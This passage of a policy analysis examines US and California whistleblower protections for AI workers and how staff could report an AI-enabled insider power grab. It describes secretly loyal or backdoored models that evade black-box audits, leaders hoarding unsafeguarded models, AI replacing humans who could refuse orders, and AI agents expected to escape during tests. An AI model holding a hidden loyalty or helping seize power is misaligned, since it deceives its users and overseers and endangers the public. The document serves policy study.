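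An AI violation can be a breach of any federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law forbids the danger. The danger standard is the same as in the Whistleblower Protection Act and, unlike SB 53's, has no threshold for casualties or damage.

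The words "failure to appropriately respond" could leave first warnings unprotected. Suppose a tester discovers on Monday that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and tells a manager that afternoon. The company has not yet failed to respond. If the manager fires the tester on Tuesday, the company could argue that Monday's report described a danger but not an AI violation. A second report, made after managers had ignored the first, would fit the text better. The bill protects employees who reasonably but wrongly believe that a violation has occurred, such as someone who misjudges the company's response, but this may not help someone who reported before any response was due.

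In other ways the bill is very broad. It sets no computing threshold or minimum revenue and applies to almost any business that pays people for work. It would cover a hospital that uses an AI system to decide which patients to treat first, and a start-up that has never trained a large model. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, describes the bill as an attempt to shield "tech workers and others". The bill does exclude common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation systems.

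### Who gets protection, and whom they can tell

Section 2(6) of the bill protects employees and independent contractors, both current and former. Sayidali and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that a later version, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed as an amendment to the annual defence bill, improves on the original by also covering contractors. The same three writers had described the bill correctly five weeks earlier, in a joint analysis by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch runs, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

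The bill also bars retaliation in the terms of "post-employment". A company probably could not cancel a former employee's vested equity because that person had told Congress about a danger. It could still try to do so if the person had told a newspaper, because the bill protects reports only to:

- the attorney general or the appropriate regulatory official;
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency;
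- any member or committee of Congress;
- a supervisor, or a colleague whom the person reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem.

People can choose any of these without telling the company first. The text does not limit the agencies to federal ones, so a report to California's attorney general would probably count. Gitau and colleagues still want Congress to name state regulators and attorneys general in the text.

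The bill only partly protects outside evaluators. It restrains an "employer", defined as someone who pays the person for work. An evaluation group could not fire its researcher for telling a regulator about an AI developer's violation, because the bill does not require the violation to be the employer's own. But the developer could cut off the researcher's access to its models, and the researcher would probably have no claim against the developer because it never paid them.

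### From complaint to court

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The bill's procedure and standard of proof come from the federal whistleblower law for airline workers. The employee need only show that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action. If the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, the employee can sue in federal court, unless the employee caused the delay in bad faith. Either side can have a jury trial.

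The bill's deadlines could mislead employees. It allows a lawsuit up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after the employee learned the key facts, with an outer limit of ten years. But an employee must complain to the Labor Department before suing. The airline law allows 90 days for that complaint, and the bill sets no other deadline. An employee who lost their job in January and complained in June, relying on the six-year limit, might therefore be too late. Congress could fix this by writing a longer deadline into the bill, such as the 180 days that Sarbanes-Oxley allows.

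An employee who wins must get their job back with the same seniority and receive twice the back pay owed, with interest, plus compensation that includes legal costs. The Labor Department or the court can add any other appropriate remedy.

No contract or company policy can waive these rights, and an employer cannot force the employee into arbitration or mediation first. SB 53 does not ban forced arbitration, so this would help employees in California whose contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator.

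### The three federal texts

Members of Congress have put forward two other texts. Grassley and Coons submitted their amendment, S.Amdt. 6115, in June 2026. Earlier that month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a much larger proposal to regulate AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes the draft's whistleblower section.

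Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections "nearly identical" to the bill's. The entries below marked "as in the bill" rely on that description, so they may miss small differences in wording that could matter in court.

| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Grassley–Coons amendment | Great American AI Act draft, according to its summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees and independent contractors |
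| Reports of lawbreaking | Any breach of federal law connected with AI | As in the bill | A breach of federal AI law |
| Reports of danger that breaks no law | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | As in the bill | Not listed |
| Reports of weak security around advanced AI | Yes | As in the bill | Only if it breaches federal AI law |
| Recipients | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, colleagues who can act | As in the bill | Not listed |
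| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation, legal costs | As in the bill | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation, legal costs |
| Ban on waivers and forced arbitration | Yes | As in the bill | Not listed |
| State AI laws | No override | No override reported | Overrides laws aimed at model development for three years |

The bill would probably protect the engineer who expected AI agents to escape and attack hospitals, because managers had refused to pause the tests and no casualty threshold applies. The amendment would probably protect the engineer too. To be protected under the Great American AI Act draft, the engineer would need to report a breach of federal AI law, such as a broken promise in the company's safety framework.

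### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In mid-July 2026, PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it there with no recorded activity. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that signed a letter in favour of the bill, none of which is an AI developer.

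The amendment had a better chance because Congress passes a defence bill every year. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it among more than 500 amendments that senators submitted on June 24. It was "ordered to lie on the table", which means that senators had not rejected it and could take it up later.

The amendments filed for the Senate floor never reached it, because Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July over the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. In September, after the Senate had failed by 50 votes to 46 to bring its bill to the floor, the watchdog group POGO wrote that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only its committee's text, which does not include amendments filed for the floor. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia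 Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House bill with the committee's version.

The amendment could still become law, because negotiators sometimes add measures that neither chamber has voted on. It is unclear whether they have done so this year. Readers can check by searching the final defence bill for the phrase "AI security vulnerability".

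The Great American AI Act had not been formally introduced as of June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and was still a draft when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it in August. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers expected it to fail in committee or in the full House because of opposition from parts of the industry and from members of Congress.

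This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

### What a federal override would do to SB 53

The Great American AI Act draft would override any state or local law "specifically targeting the development of AI models" for three years. It would not override generally applicable laws, court-made remedies, or laws on the use or deployment of AI.

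The draft would probably suspend many of the duties that SB 53 places on companies, although California could argue that some of them, such as the reports due when a company releases a model, concern deployment. The draft would replace most of these duties with close federal equivalents, including a published safety framework, and would keep the revenue threshold and the deadlines for reporting incidents. It would add independent audits and fines of up to $1 million a day.

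It is harder to tell what would happen to section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, which protects covered employees who warn of a catastrophic danger. A company could argue that the section regulates AI development, since it applies only to businesses that train very large models. An employee could reply that it governs how employers treat their staff, not how they develop models. Both arguments are plausible. A court might decide the question only after a company had fired someone, and until then a cautious employee would have to assume that the protection might not exist.

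If the company's argument succeeded, covered employees would lose protection for warning of a danger that involves no violation of law. They could also lose the anonymous internal channel and its monthly updates. The draft's whistleblower section, as its summary describes it, would not replace that protection or the channel.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, presents the draft as raising leading state whistleblower laws to a national standard. That description is fair for contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, and for employees in states with no AI law, but the draft could remove a protection that a safety researcher in San Francisco has now.

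California Labor Code 1102.5 would survive because it applies to employers generally. It also covers breaches of federal law, so any employee in California could still report a company for breaking its new federal framework. New York's section 740, including its protection for reports of danger, would survive for the same reason.

Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) records that civil society, AI safety advocates and labour groups criticised the override. The damage to whistleblowers could be avoided with one sentence exempting state laws that forbid retaliation or require reporting channels for employees.

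### Proposed amendments to the bill

Gitau and colleagues support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but propose about a dozen changes. The most useful change would delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", so that the bill would protect any report of a substantial and specific danger. They argue that the phrase makes employees establish both the danger and the poor response, and that an employer could cite any cosmetic step as an appropriate response. They somewhat overstate the burden, since a reasonable belief is enough. But the deletion would also protect a tester who gives the first warning.

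They would also extend the bill to cover reports of breaches of state AI laws, because the states are legislating faster than Congress. As written, the bill does not protect a researcher who reports only that a company has broken the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. They accept that a federal law protecting reports about state law would add legal complications.

Another change would protect anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This would cover evaluators, who may see that a developer has reported their results selectively. It would prohibit both the developer and the evaluator's own employer from retaliating. Congress and the courts have made similar extensions. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), for instance, the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a public company's contractors.

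The bill does not mention equity, and courts have not settled whether back pay includes shares that an employee had yet to earn. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, double back pay for a year would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000, about what the engineer would have earned that year anyway. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include equity expressly.

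They also propose a ban on contracts that discourage protected reports, modelled on SEC Rule 21F-17. The bill already makes the rights it grants impossible to waive, but an unenforceable clause can still keep an employee silent.

Gitau and colleagues' proposal on public disclosure goes furthest. It would protect someone who goes to the press after other channels have failed to act within a reasonable time. It would also protect someone who goes to the press because they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent and serious, or that reporting elsewhere would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. The aim is to help employees who must now keep quiet or give up all protection when an official report brings no action. The proposal would not cover classified information. The Whistleblower Protection Act already lets most federal employees disclose a danger to anyone if the material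 is not secret, so Gitau and colleagues concede too much when they call the proposal unprecedented in the United States. It would still be a large change for private companies.

The table gives the remaining proposals.

| Proposed change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Protect people who help another whistleblower or refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal | Federal employees already have both protections |
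| Fine individuals up to $10,000 and organisations up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue per violation | The bill makes companies compensate the employee but does not penalise the retaliation itself |
| Make deliberate retaliation a crime | Managers would risk personal punishment, not only their company's money |
| Presume retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of a report, unless it can show otherwise | Employees often struggle to prove why they lost their job |
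| Treat withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation, and let the employee stay and work while the complaint is pending | Losing the job can also mean losing the right to live in the country |
| Let an official seek a court order once there is reasonable cause to believe retaliation occurred | The employee could keep the job during the case |

A fine based on revenue would be large enough for a big developer to notice. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $50 million per violation, compared with $10,000 under California law.

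The criminal penalties are harder to defend. The basic offence would carry up to a year in prison, but the maximum would rise to five years if the whistleblower had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Such disclosures are among the main ones the bill protects, so the higher maximum would apply in many ordinary cases. Managers might avoid disciplining anyone who had raised a safety concern, even for unrelated misconduct. Civil fines would deter companies from retaliating, with less risk of discouraging legitimate discipline.

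### Objections to a federal law

One objection, described in American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, is that national standards support innovation better than a patchwork of state laws. This is a serious argument for rules on safety tests and model documentation, where two states could impose incompatible requirements, but it is much weaker for bans on retaliation. A company that never punishes people for reporting danger complies with every state's ban, although it might still have to run slightly different reporting channels. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no clause overriding state law, so it would not end the patchwork.

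The White House has been sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That objection applies more to the Great American AI Act, which would require audits and published frameworks, than to the whistleblower bill, which does not require a company to test a model, delay a release or publish anything. The whistleblower bill's costs would come from disputes with employees.

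Those disputes are the better reason for caution. The trade groups objected to SB 53 on the grounds that researchers disagree about danger, and under the federal bill that objection would apply to every business that uses AI. An employee facing dismissal for poor work could send a supervisor an alarmed email about the company's software and then claim retaliation, and the company would have to pay to defend itself against even a weak claim.

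The bill limits such claims by requiring that the danger be substantial and specific and that the employee's belief be reasonable. An employer can still win by proving that it would have dismissed the person anyway. New York has protected reports of danger at private employers of every kind since its 2021 amendment took effect, so Congress could find out how many weak claims followed there. If there were many, it could limit the danger standard to companies that develop AI models, though this would leave out people such as the hospital's staff.

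Another worry is that more reports would lead to more leaks, since a congressional office may not keep the details of a model's weaknesses secure. The bill partly addresses this by excluding disclosures to the press and by protecting only a "lawful act". But the requirement that the act be lawful could also leave honest reports unprotected. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. If an employee gave a senator test results that showed a danger but no violation, the company could argue that the employee had unlawfully disclosed a trade secret and so had no protection. Gitau and colleagues propose no amendment that deals with this directly, but Congress could extend the immunity to any report the bill protects, provided it is made in confidence to a public official.

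## Reporting an illegitimate power grab inside a company

In an insider power grab, the people in charge use AI to gain control while evading lawful checks, which include boards, regulators, courts, elections and the ability of ordinary staff to refuse an order. The danger comes from those people, whereas a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous whoever runs the company. An employee who reports a power grab has to show what somebody is trying to do, which is usually harder than showing what a model did in a test.

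### Power grabs and office politics

People often compete for power inside companies, mostly lawfully. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Recruiting allies, threatening to resign and voting out a rival can be ruthless, but they don't evade lawful checks on power.

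The word "coup" is a poor guide to whether an illegitimate power grab has occurred. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, testified that after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, directors heard that he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, so its decision was not a power grab, whether or not it was wise.

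An employee who is unsure whether something is an illegitimate power grab can ask which check somebody is avoiding, and whether the people responsible for that check know about it. An executive who tells the board and customers that a shopping assistant will favour the company's own products has hidden nothing from them, but one who secretly trains it to favour political allies gives them no chance to object. It also matters whether the person is trying to gain control, because a manager who hides an overspent budget evades a check too, but is not using AI to gain power over anyone.

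### Three routes to power

People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers who obey and officials who keep working. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently capable AI could do that work instead, so that a very small group, or even one person, could take control of an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

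The first is the secret loyalty, which an AI company's leaders could build into systems that other people rely on. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) uses a definition in which such a loyalty becomes active only under a private condition. An auditor who can only question the finished model may have to guess that condition to find the loyalty. The engineers who prepare the training data could see it directly, unless someone has hidden the data from them.

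Leaders could also keep the best model for themselves and use it to plan strategy, develop weapons, persuade people or break into computers. Staff who manage accounts and computing power could notice a version of the model with no safeguards, a large block of computing time with no named project, or an account whose activity nobody logs. None of these signs would prove much alone, because companies routinely test unreleased models internally and, as the Hugging Face incident showed, sometimes switch off safeguards to do so.

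The remaining route is to use AI to replace the people who could refuse orders. Soldiers might refuse a head of government's order to fire on protesters, but AI systems loyal only to that leader would obey it. The engineers who adapt a model for a military customer would see whose instructions it puts first and whether it can refuse an unlawful order. Officials who buy the system might see this in the contract.

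| Route | Possible trace | Who might see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalty | Undocumented training data; a training run that skipped review | Staff who prepare data, train models or examine their internal workings | A confidential project, or poor record-keeping |
| Exclusive access | Unlogged accounts; unexplained computing time; a private copy without safeguards | Security, infrastructure and finance staff | Research on an unreleased model |
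| Replacing people who could refuse | Instructions that put one person's orders above the law; removal of human approval | Engineers on government projects; procurement officials; the people replaced | An ordinary attempt to save money or time |

These traces are inferences from how companies train and run models, because no frontier developer is publicly known to have attempted such a thing. The closest public example is a minor one from February 2025, when users found that xAI's Grok chatbot had been instructed to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without approval. Users could find it because Grok would reveal its written instructions. A loyalty trained into the model's weights would have been much harder for outsiders to find.

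Davidson and colleagues support whistleblower protections alongside other safeguards. They want AI companies to adopt rules against this kind of misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider. The company rules would also help whistleblowers, because an employee can more easily show that someone broke a written rule than that someone wants too much power.

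### What senior staff told OpenAI's board

The 2023 crisis at OpenAI is a useful test of whether employees are the first to notice misconduct by leaders, because the directors were trying to decide whether they could trust their chief executive. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI attempted an insider power grab that year.

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI, but it depended on the company's managers for information. Helen Toner, a former director, said the board first learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, as Tong reported in *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster*. Toner also accused CEO Sam Altman of withholding information and "in some cases outright lying to the board", according to Fortune (2024). The directors therefore had their own suspicions, but they needed insiders to provide evidence.

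Much of it came from two senior executives. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and director, had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. After he discussed his concerns with Toner, McCauley and a third independent director, Adam D'Angelo, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. These details come from the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

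Murati had also written directly to Altman. Seetharaman quotes a memo, marked as visible only to Altman, in which Murati complained that constant panic was creating "chaos and churn". In one section of his own memo, Sutskever accused Altman of subtly retaliating for Murati's feedback.

Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, sent his memo in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman, the chief executive, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. A junior engineer would have had more to fear than Sutskever and no easy way to reach the directors.

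The episode supports the claim that insiders are the first to see misconduct by leaders, but only for insiders close to those leaders. Murati and Sutskever worked with Altman every day, but most of OpenAI's staff did not, and nothing suggests they had seen the same evidence.

### How the board used the evidence

The board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, without checking much of what it had been told. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described, because it "didn't occur" to him. He also said he knew of no discussion among the directors about interviewing them.

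One accusation in Sutskever's memo relied on secondhand information about GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released that month. The memo accused Altman of misrepresenting to Murati what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about sending the model to the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever had heard this from Murati and never asked Kwon. In 2025, he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had opposed it. He said that the episode had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

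The accusation might still have been true, but the directors could have checked it within days by asking Kwon and reading the safety board's records.

The directors had a reason to hurry. According to TechSpot, Toner said they expected Altman to do everything possible to undermine them once he suspected anything. That may justify not warning him, but it does not explain why they did not quietly check the main accusations first. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

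### Why most staff backed Altman

By the end of the following Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever was among those who signed. The signatories complained that the board had given no evidence for its accusations, Fortune (2023) reported.

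Murati also wanted Altman to stay. She testified that he had been deceptive at times, but that she had pressed the board for a fuller justification and feared that OpenAI would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Both main sources of evidence against Altman therefore ended up supporting his return. He was back within days, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

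Employees had a financial reason to sign. A planned share sale valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and nearly 800 employees stood to profit from it, according to a summary of Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* by TBPN Digest (2025). Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone, so threatening to leave carried little risk. Toner suggested that staff may also have been told they had to choose between Altman's return and the company's destruction, according to Entrepreneur. Or they may simply have thought Altman was a good chief executive.

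We cannot tell from the signatures how much each reason mattered. They also do not show that 97 percent of staff would have tolerated serious misconduct, because the board had not shown staff the evidence. The board could hardly have published the screenshots without exposing Murati as their source, but it could have announced an independent investigation and explained in general terms what it would cover. A board that removes a popular leader because of confidential reports has to persuade people who have not read them, and OpenAI's directors had not prepared for that.

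### The review and later testimony

OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but had not conducted a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, and found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in him.

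The review had access to far more evidence than the old board had gathered. However, OpenAI did not publish the report (OODA Loop, 2024), and the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust (Fortune, 2024). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what WilmerHale concluded about the GPT-4 Turbo accusation. The board did announce an anonymous whistleblower hotline for all employees and contractors, which gave junior staff a channel for raising concerns that had not existed in 2023.

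Two non-profit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, released "The OpenAI Files" in June 2025. It collects complaints about OpenAI's leadership from court papers, press reports and former staff. Much of it was already public, as Nolan wrote in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025). It is most useful for showing that more than two people raised concerns, and over more than one week. Dario and Daniela Amodei, for example, criticised Altman after leaving OpenAI in 2020, although they later founded a competitor, Anthropic.

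The testimony of Murati, McCauley and Sutskever became public through Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether the three witnesses' accounts of Altman were accurate. OPB reported that OpenAI had dismissed Musk's allegations as sour grapes from a rival.

Whistleblower law would probably not have protected Murati or Sutskever in 2023. Lying to colleagues and setting them against each other is usually legal, and no law required a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Employees would be better protected today if a large developer had promised such a review in its SB 53 framework, because any of them could report a breach of that promise.

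### Few witnesses, and perhaps fewer later

A power grab might involve so few people that none of them would report it. An executive could ask one trusted engineer to build a secret loyalty into an AI model and tell nobody else.

A plan is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. Suppose that each person who knows has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 88 percent. If only three know, it is 27 percent. An executive planning a power grab would also choose people who seemed loyal, so the true chance could be much lower.

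But by the same arithmetic, protection is more valuable when there are few witnesses. If better protection raised each person's chance of reporting from 10 to 30 percent, the chance of a report from three people would rise from 27 to 66 percent. For 20 people, it would rise from 88 percent to more than 99 percent. The executive also takes a risk with each person they ask, because someone who refuses already knows the plan and could report it.

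Automation is a harder problem because if AI agents prepare the training data, run the training and check the results, an executive may not need an engineer to build a secret loyalty into a model. A whistleblower law cannot help if no employee sees the wrongdoing, so it will be most useful while building a model still takes many people. A company could keep some human witnesses by requiring two people from different teams to approve any change to a model's training. It could also store the records where no executive can delete them, and train its models to refuse to build secret loyalties, although someone with enough control over training might remove that refusal.

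Reorganisations can also remove the people most likely to look for a power grab. According to The Mendocino Voice, Rosie Campbell testified that her team at OpenAI, AGI Readiness, was particularly worried about concentrations of power. She learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve the team.

Loyal or well-paid staff may also stay silent, which is a reasonable worry given the letter of November 2023. But signing a letter for a popular boss is different from helping to hide a crime or a coup. Murati supported Altman's return even though she had supplied evidence against him, so loyalty does not always prevent people from reporting. One well-documented report can start an investigation, even if most of the company disagrees with it. Loyalty becomes a bigger obstacle afterwards, if staff refuse to cooperate with investigators or threaten to leave.

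### An executive orders a hidden loyalty

Suppose the chief executive of a large frontier developer in San Francisco wants more influence over the government. The company sells a model to federal agencies, and the executive orders an engineer to train it to secretly favour options that help the executive whenever officials ask about AI rules, contracts or appointments. The engineer must keep the training data out of the documentation. The company is private, and a non-profit board controls it. The engineer refuses and reports the order, and the company fires them.

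SB 53 probably does not protect this report as a warning of danger. The engineer may not be a covered employee, because the people best placed to build a loyalty into a model are those who train it, and their jobs may not include managing safety incidents. Even if the engineer is covered, the report may not qualify, because a model that quietly gives biased advice could change who governs without reaching the act's threshold for catastrophic risk.

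The result could differ for a model that controls armed drones and secretly obeys the executive. Such a model would evade its user's control, which is one of the routes to catastrophic risk in SB 53, and it could foreseeably kill more than 50 people. The act therefore protects a report of a secret loyalty only if the loyalty could cause mass violence or destruction.

California Labor Code 1102.5 offers more protection if the engineer can identify a law that the order would break. Fraud is the obvious candidate, but federal wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of two people who had closed lanes to a bridge as political revenge, because they had not aimed to obtain either. An executive who only wanted political influence could make a similar argument.

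The sale weakens that argument. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Court held that someone who uses a material lie to win a contract can commit fraud even if they don't intend the buyer to lose money. If the company tells an agency that its model is impartial and the agency pays for it, the engineer has good reason to suspect fraud. Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. Because the customer is the federal government, the False Claims Act might protect the engineer too.

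How the engineer describes the order could therefore decide the case. Saying that "the chief executive is trying to control the government" identifies no breach of law, but saying that "the company is selling the government a model that it has secretly altered and falsely described as impartial" describes a probable fraud. The fraud claim would be weaker if the company gave the model away, although the danger to the public would be the same.

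If Congress passed it, the **AI Whistleblower Protection Act** would protect a report that the order broke federal law. Armed drones with a hidden loyalty would also clearly meet the bill's standard of danger, which includes danger to national security. Biased advice to a defence agency might meet it, but it would be harder to argue that biased advice to an agency that regulates AI companies does. The bill's provision on security vulnerabilities might help an employee who reports that an executive has evaded access controls to take a private copy of a model, but it does not cover a loyalty built into a model that the company is authorised to sell.

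Protection under **securities law** depends on what the company told investors. Sarbanes-Oxley does not apply to this company because it is private. Dodd-Frank could apply if the engineer wrote to the SEC before being fired and reasonably believed that the company had misled investors. A statement to investors that the model served only its users would be false. The engineer's case would be weaker if the company had said nothing, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not breach the main SEC rule against misleading statements, although a half-truth can.

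**The duties of a non-profit board** would give directors strong reasons to act. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, told the jury that directors owe a non-profit care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. They may dismiss a chief executive who does not advance that mission. Schizer also said that a board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and falsely said none was needed, even if the model turned out to be safe. A secret loyalty would be a more serious deception, and it would serve the executive instead of the mission.

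But these duties govern how directors treat the organisation and do not stop the company from firing the engineer. Section 1102.5 may not even cover a report to an outside director of the non-profit, because the director may be neither a colleague nor someone with direct authority over the engineer.

The table compares the biased adviser with the armed drones. It assumes that the engineer reports to someone the law recognises.

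| Law | Loyalty that biases advice to officials | Loyalty in armed drones |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, warning of danger | No, the harm is below the threshold | Probably, if the engineer is a covered employee |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Probably, if the report describes a fraudulent sale or another breach of law | Probably, on the same condition |
| New York Labor Law 740, if the engineer worked there | As a breach of law, but probably not as a danger to health or safety | Yes |
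| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | As a breach of federal law; unclear as a danger | Probably |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No, the company is private | No, the company is private |
| Dodd-Frank | Only if the company misled investors and the engineer told the SEC first | The same |
| Duties of a non-profit board | Directors should act, but the engineer gains no protection | The same |

### Wording that would close the gap

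Legislators could copy the phrase "abuse of authority" from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects federal employees. There, it covers an official's arbitrary use of power that harms someone's rights or brings personal gain. In a private company, it might also cover a manager who promotes a friend. Employers would have good reason to object, and courts would have to separate office grievances from attempts to seize power.

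A narrower clause could describe the conduct itself:

> A disclosure is protected if the person reasonably believes it shows that someone has done, ordered or attempted any of the following, whether or not it breaks another law:
>
> (a) giving an AI system a disposition to serve the interests of a person or group, and concealing that disposition from the system's users or the people responsible for overseeing the developer;
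>
> (b) evading a developer's controls to gain or keep private access to an AI system, in order to gain power over the developer or a public body; or
>
> (c) using an AI system to carry out an order in place of people who refused it as unlawful, or who were removed because they were expected to refuse.

Each paragraph covers one of the routes Davidson and colleagues describe, and none requires a minimum number of deaths. The first would protect the engineer in the example even if the company gave the model away. It would not cover a shop's assistant that openly recommends the shop's products, or a model that a company trains to follow its published values. Paragraph (b) would not cover ordinary research on unreleased models if the researchers had permission.

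The main risk is that rivals would use the clause in fights over who runs the company. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Someone with a similar plan could present a disagreement over strategy as a power grab. The clause limits this because it depends on facts that an investigator can check, such as what the training data contained, who approved it and who knew. It would not have protected Sutskever's complaints that Altman set executives against each other. It also would not require a board to dismiss anyone before investigating.

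The word "reasonably" must also allow for how little an employee may see. An engineer who is ordered to add unexplained training data and keep it secret may not know what the executive plans to do with the model. If the law required proof of the whole plan, it would protect employees only after the plan had nearly succeeded. Paragraph (a) therefore covers only the loyalty and its concealment, not the executive's aim.

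A large developer in California could create some of this protection without new legislation. If its published framework banned concealed loyalties and required two people to approve every change to a model's training, any employee who saw an executive break those promises could report a breach of SB 53.

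## Choosing whom to tell and what to reveal

Whether the law protects an employee who gives a warning often depends on whom they tell. The recipients the law recognises cannot always fix the problem. A manager can stop a test within minutes, while an attorney general may need weeks to understand what the test was.

The table compares the main choices for a covered employee in California who warns of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

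| Recipient | Power to act | Technical competence | Is the report protected? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Can pause a test or delay a release at once | Usually high | Yes | The manager accepted the risk already, or is taking part |
| Anonymous internal line | Can start an internal inquiry | Depends on who investigates | Usually | Few people knew the facts, so colleagues can guess who reported them |
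| Board | Can overrule or dismiss the chief executive | Varies | Uncertain for outside directors | Directors get most of their information from the managers they oversee |
| California's attorney general | Can investigate and sue over breaches of law | Limited so far | Yes | The danger may break no law that the office can enforce |
| Federal agency | Depends on the agency | High in a few offices | Yes | No agency has general power over AI safety |
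| Congress | Can hold hearings, demand documents and change the law | Limited | Unclear | Members act slowly or split by party |
| Outside evaluator | Can advise or publish, within its contract | High | No | The company can restrict its access |
| Press and public | Can put pressure on everyone else | Varies | No | The warning attracts attention but nobody checks the facts |

An employee can tell more than one of these, and can see a lawyer before telling any of them.

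### Managers, internal lines and boards

A manager is usually the right person to tell first about an ordinary safety problem. Managers understand the work, and a dated written message to them is evidence of what the company knew. New York Labor Law section 740 generally requires employees to tell a supervisor before they go to a public body. Telling the manager first is a mistake if the manager may be part of a power grab or is likely to destroy evidence.

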